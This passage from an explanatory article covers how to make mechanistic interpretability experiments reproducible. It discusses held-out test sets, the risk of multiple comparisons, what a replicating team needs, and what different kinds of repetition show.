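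The design also limits how far researchers can search for a favourable result. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for a single final test. Without some such limit, a useless variable with a 5% chance of passing at any one site would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at one or more of 20 independent sites.

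### What a second team needs

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way to check experiments. They describe a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly right but had used methods too inconsistent to compare. The dispute over matrices and cosets fits that description. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing guidelines through continuous, collaborative review.

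To repeat a study like the first team's, another team would need:

- the exact version of the network, and the high-level model
- the sentences, their labels and the written labelling rule, together with how the researchers chose the base and source pairs
- the site, the size of the subspace, the permitted maps, the random seed, and the rule for stopping the search
- the alignment map that the search found
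- the score, the pass mark and the controls
- a record of the sites, variables and methods that the researchers tried and abandoned

Researchers often don't report how many attempts they made, so readers can't tell whether a result was one success in one attempt or one in 20.

What a repetition shows depends on what the second team changes.

| What the second team changes | What the same result would show |
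|---|---|
| Nothing | The first team ran and reported the analysis accurately |
| The seed, and new sentences chosen by the same rule | The result did not depend on a lucky draw |
| The labelling rule, the method or the permitted maps | The result survives other reasonable choices |
| The network | Other networks have the variable too |

The teams also have to agree on whether reproducing the result means finding the same direction or the same effect on the verb. If another team repeats the first team's search with a new seed, it may get a direction 57 degrees from the original, and every swap will still succeed.

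The second team's false claim about nouns that end in "s" would pass the first two kinds of repetition. If the team's rule is to use only nouns whose plural ends in "s" but whose singular does not, every new list will confirm the claim, however many teams try. They will discover the mistake only if somebody changes the rule to include "children".
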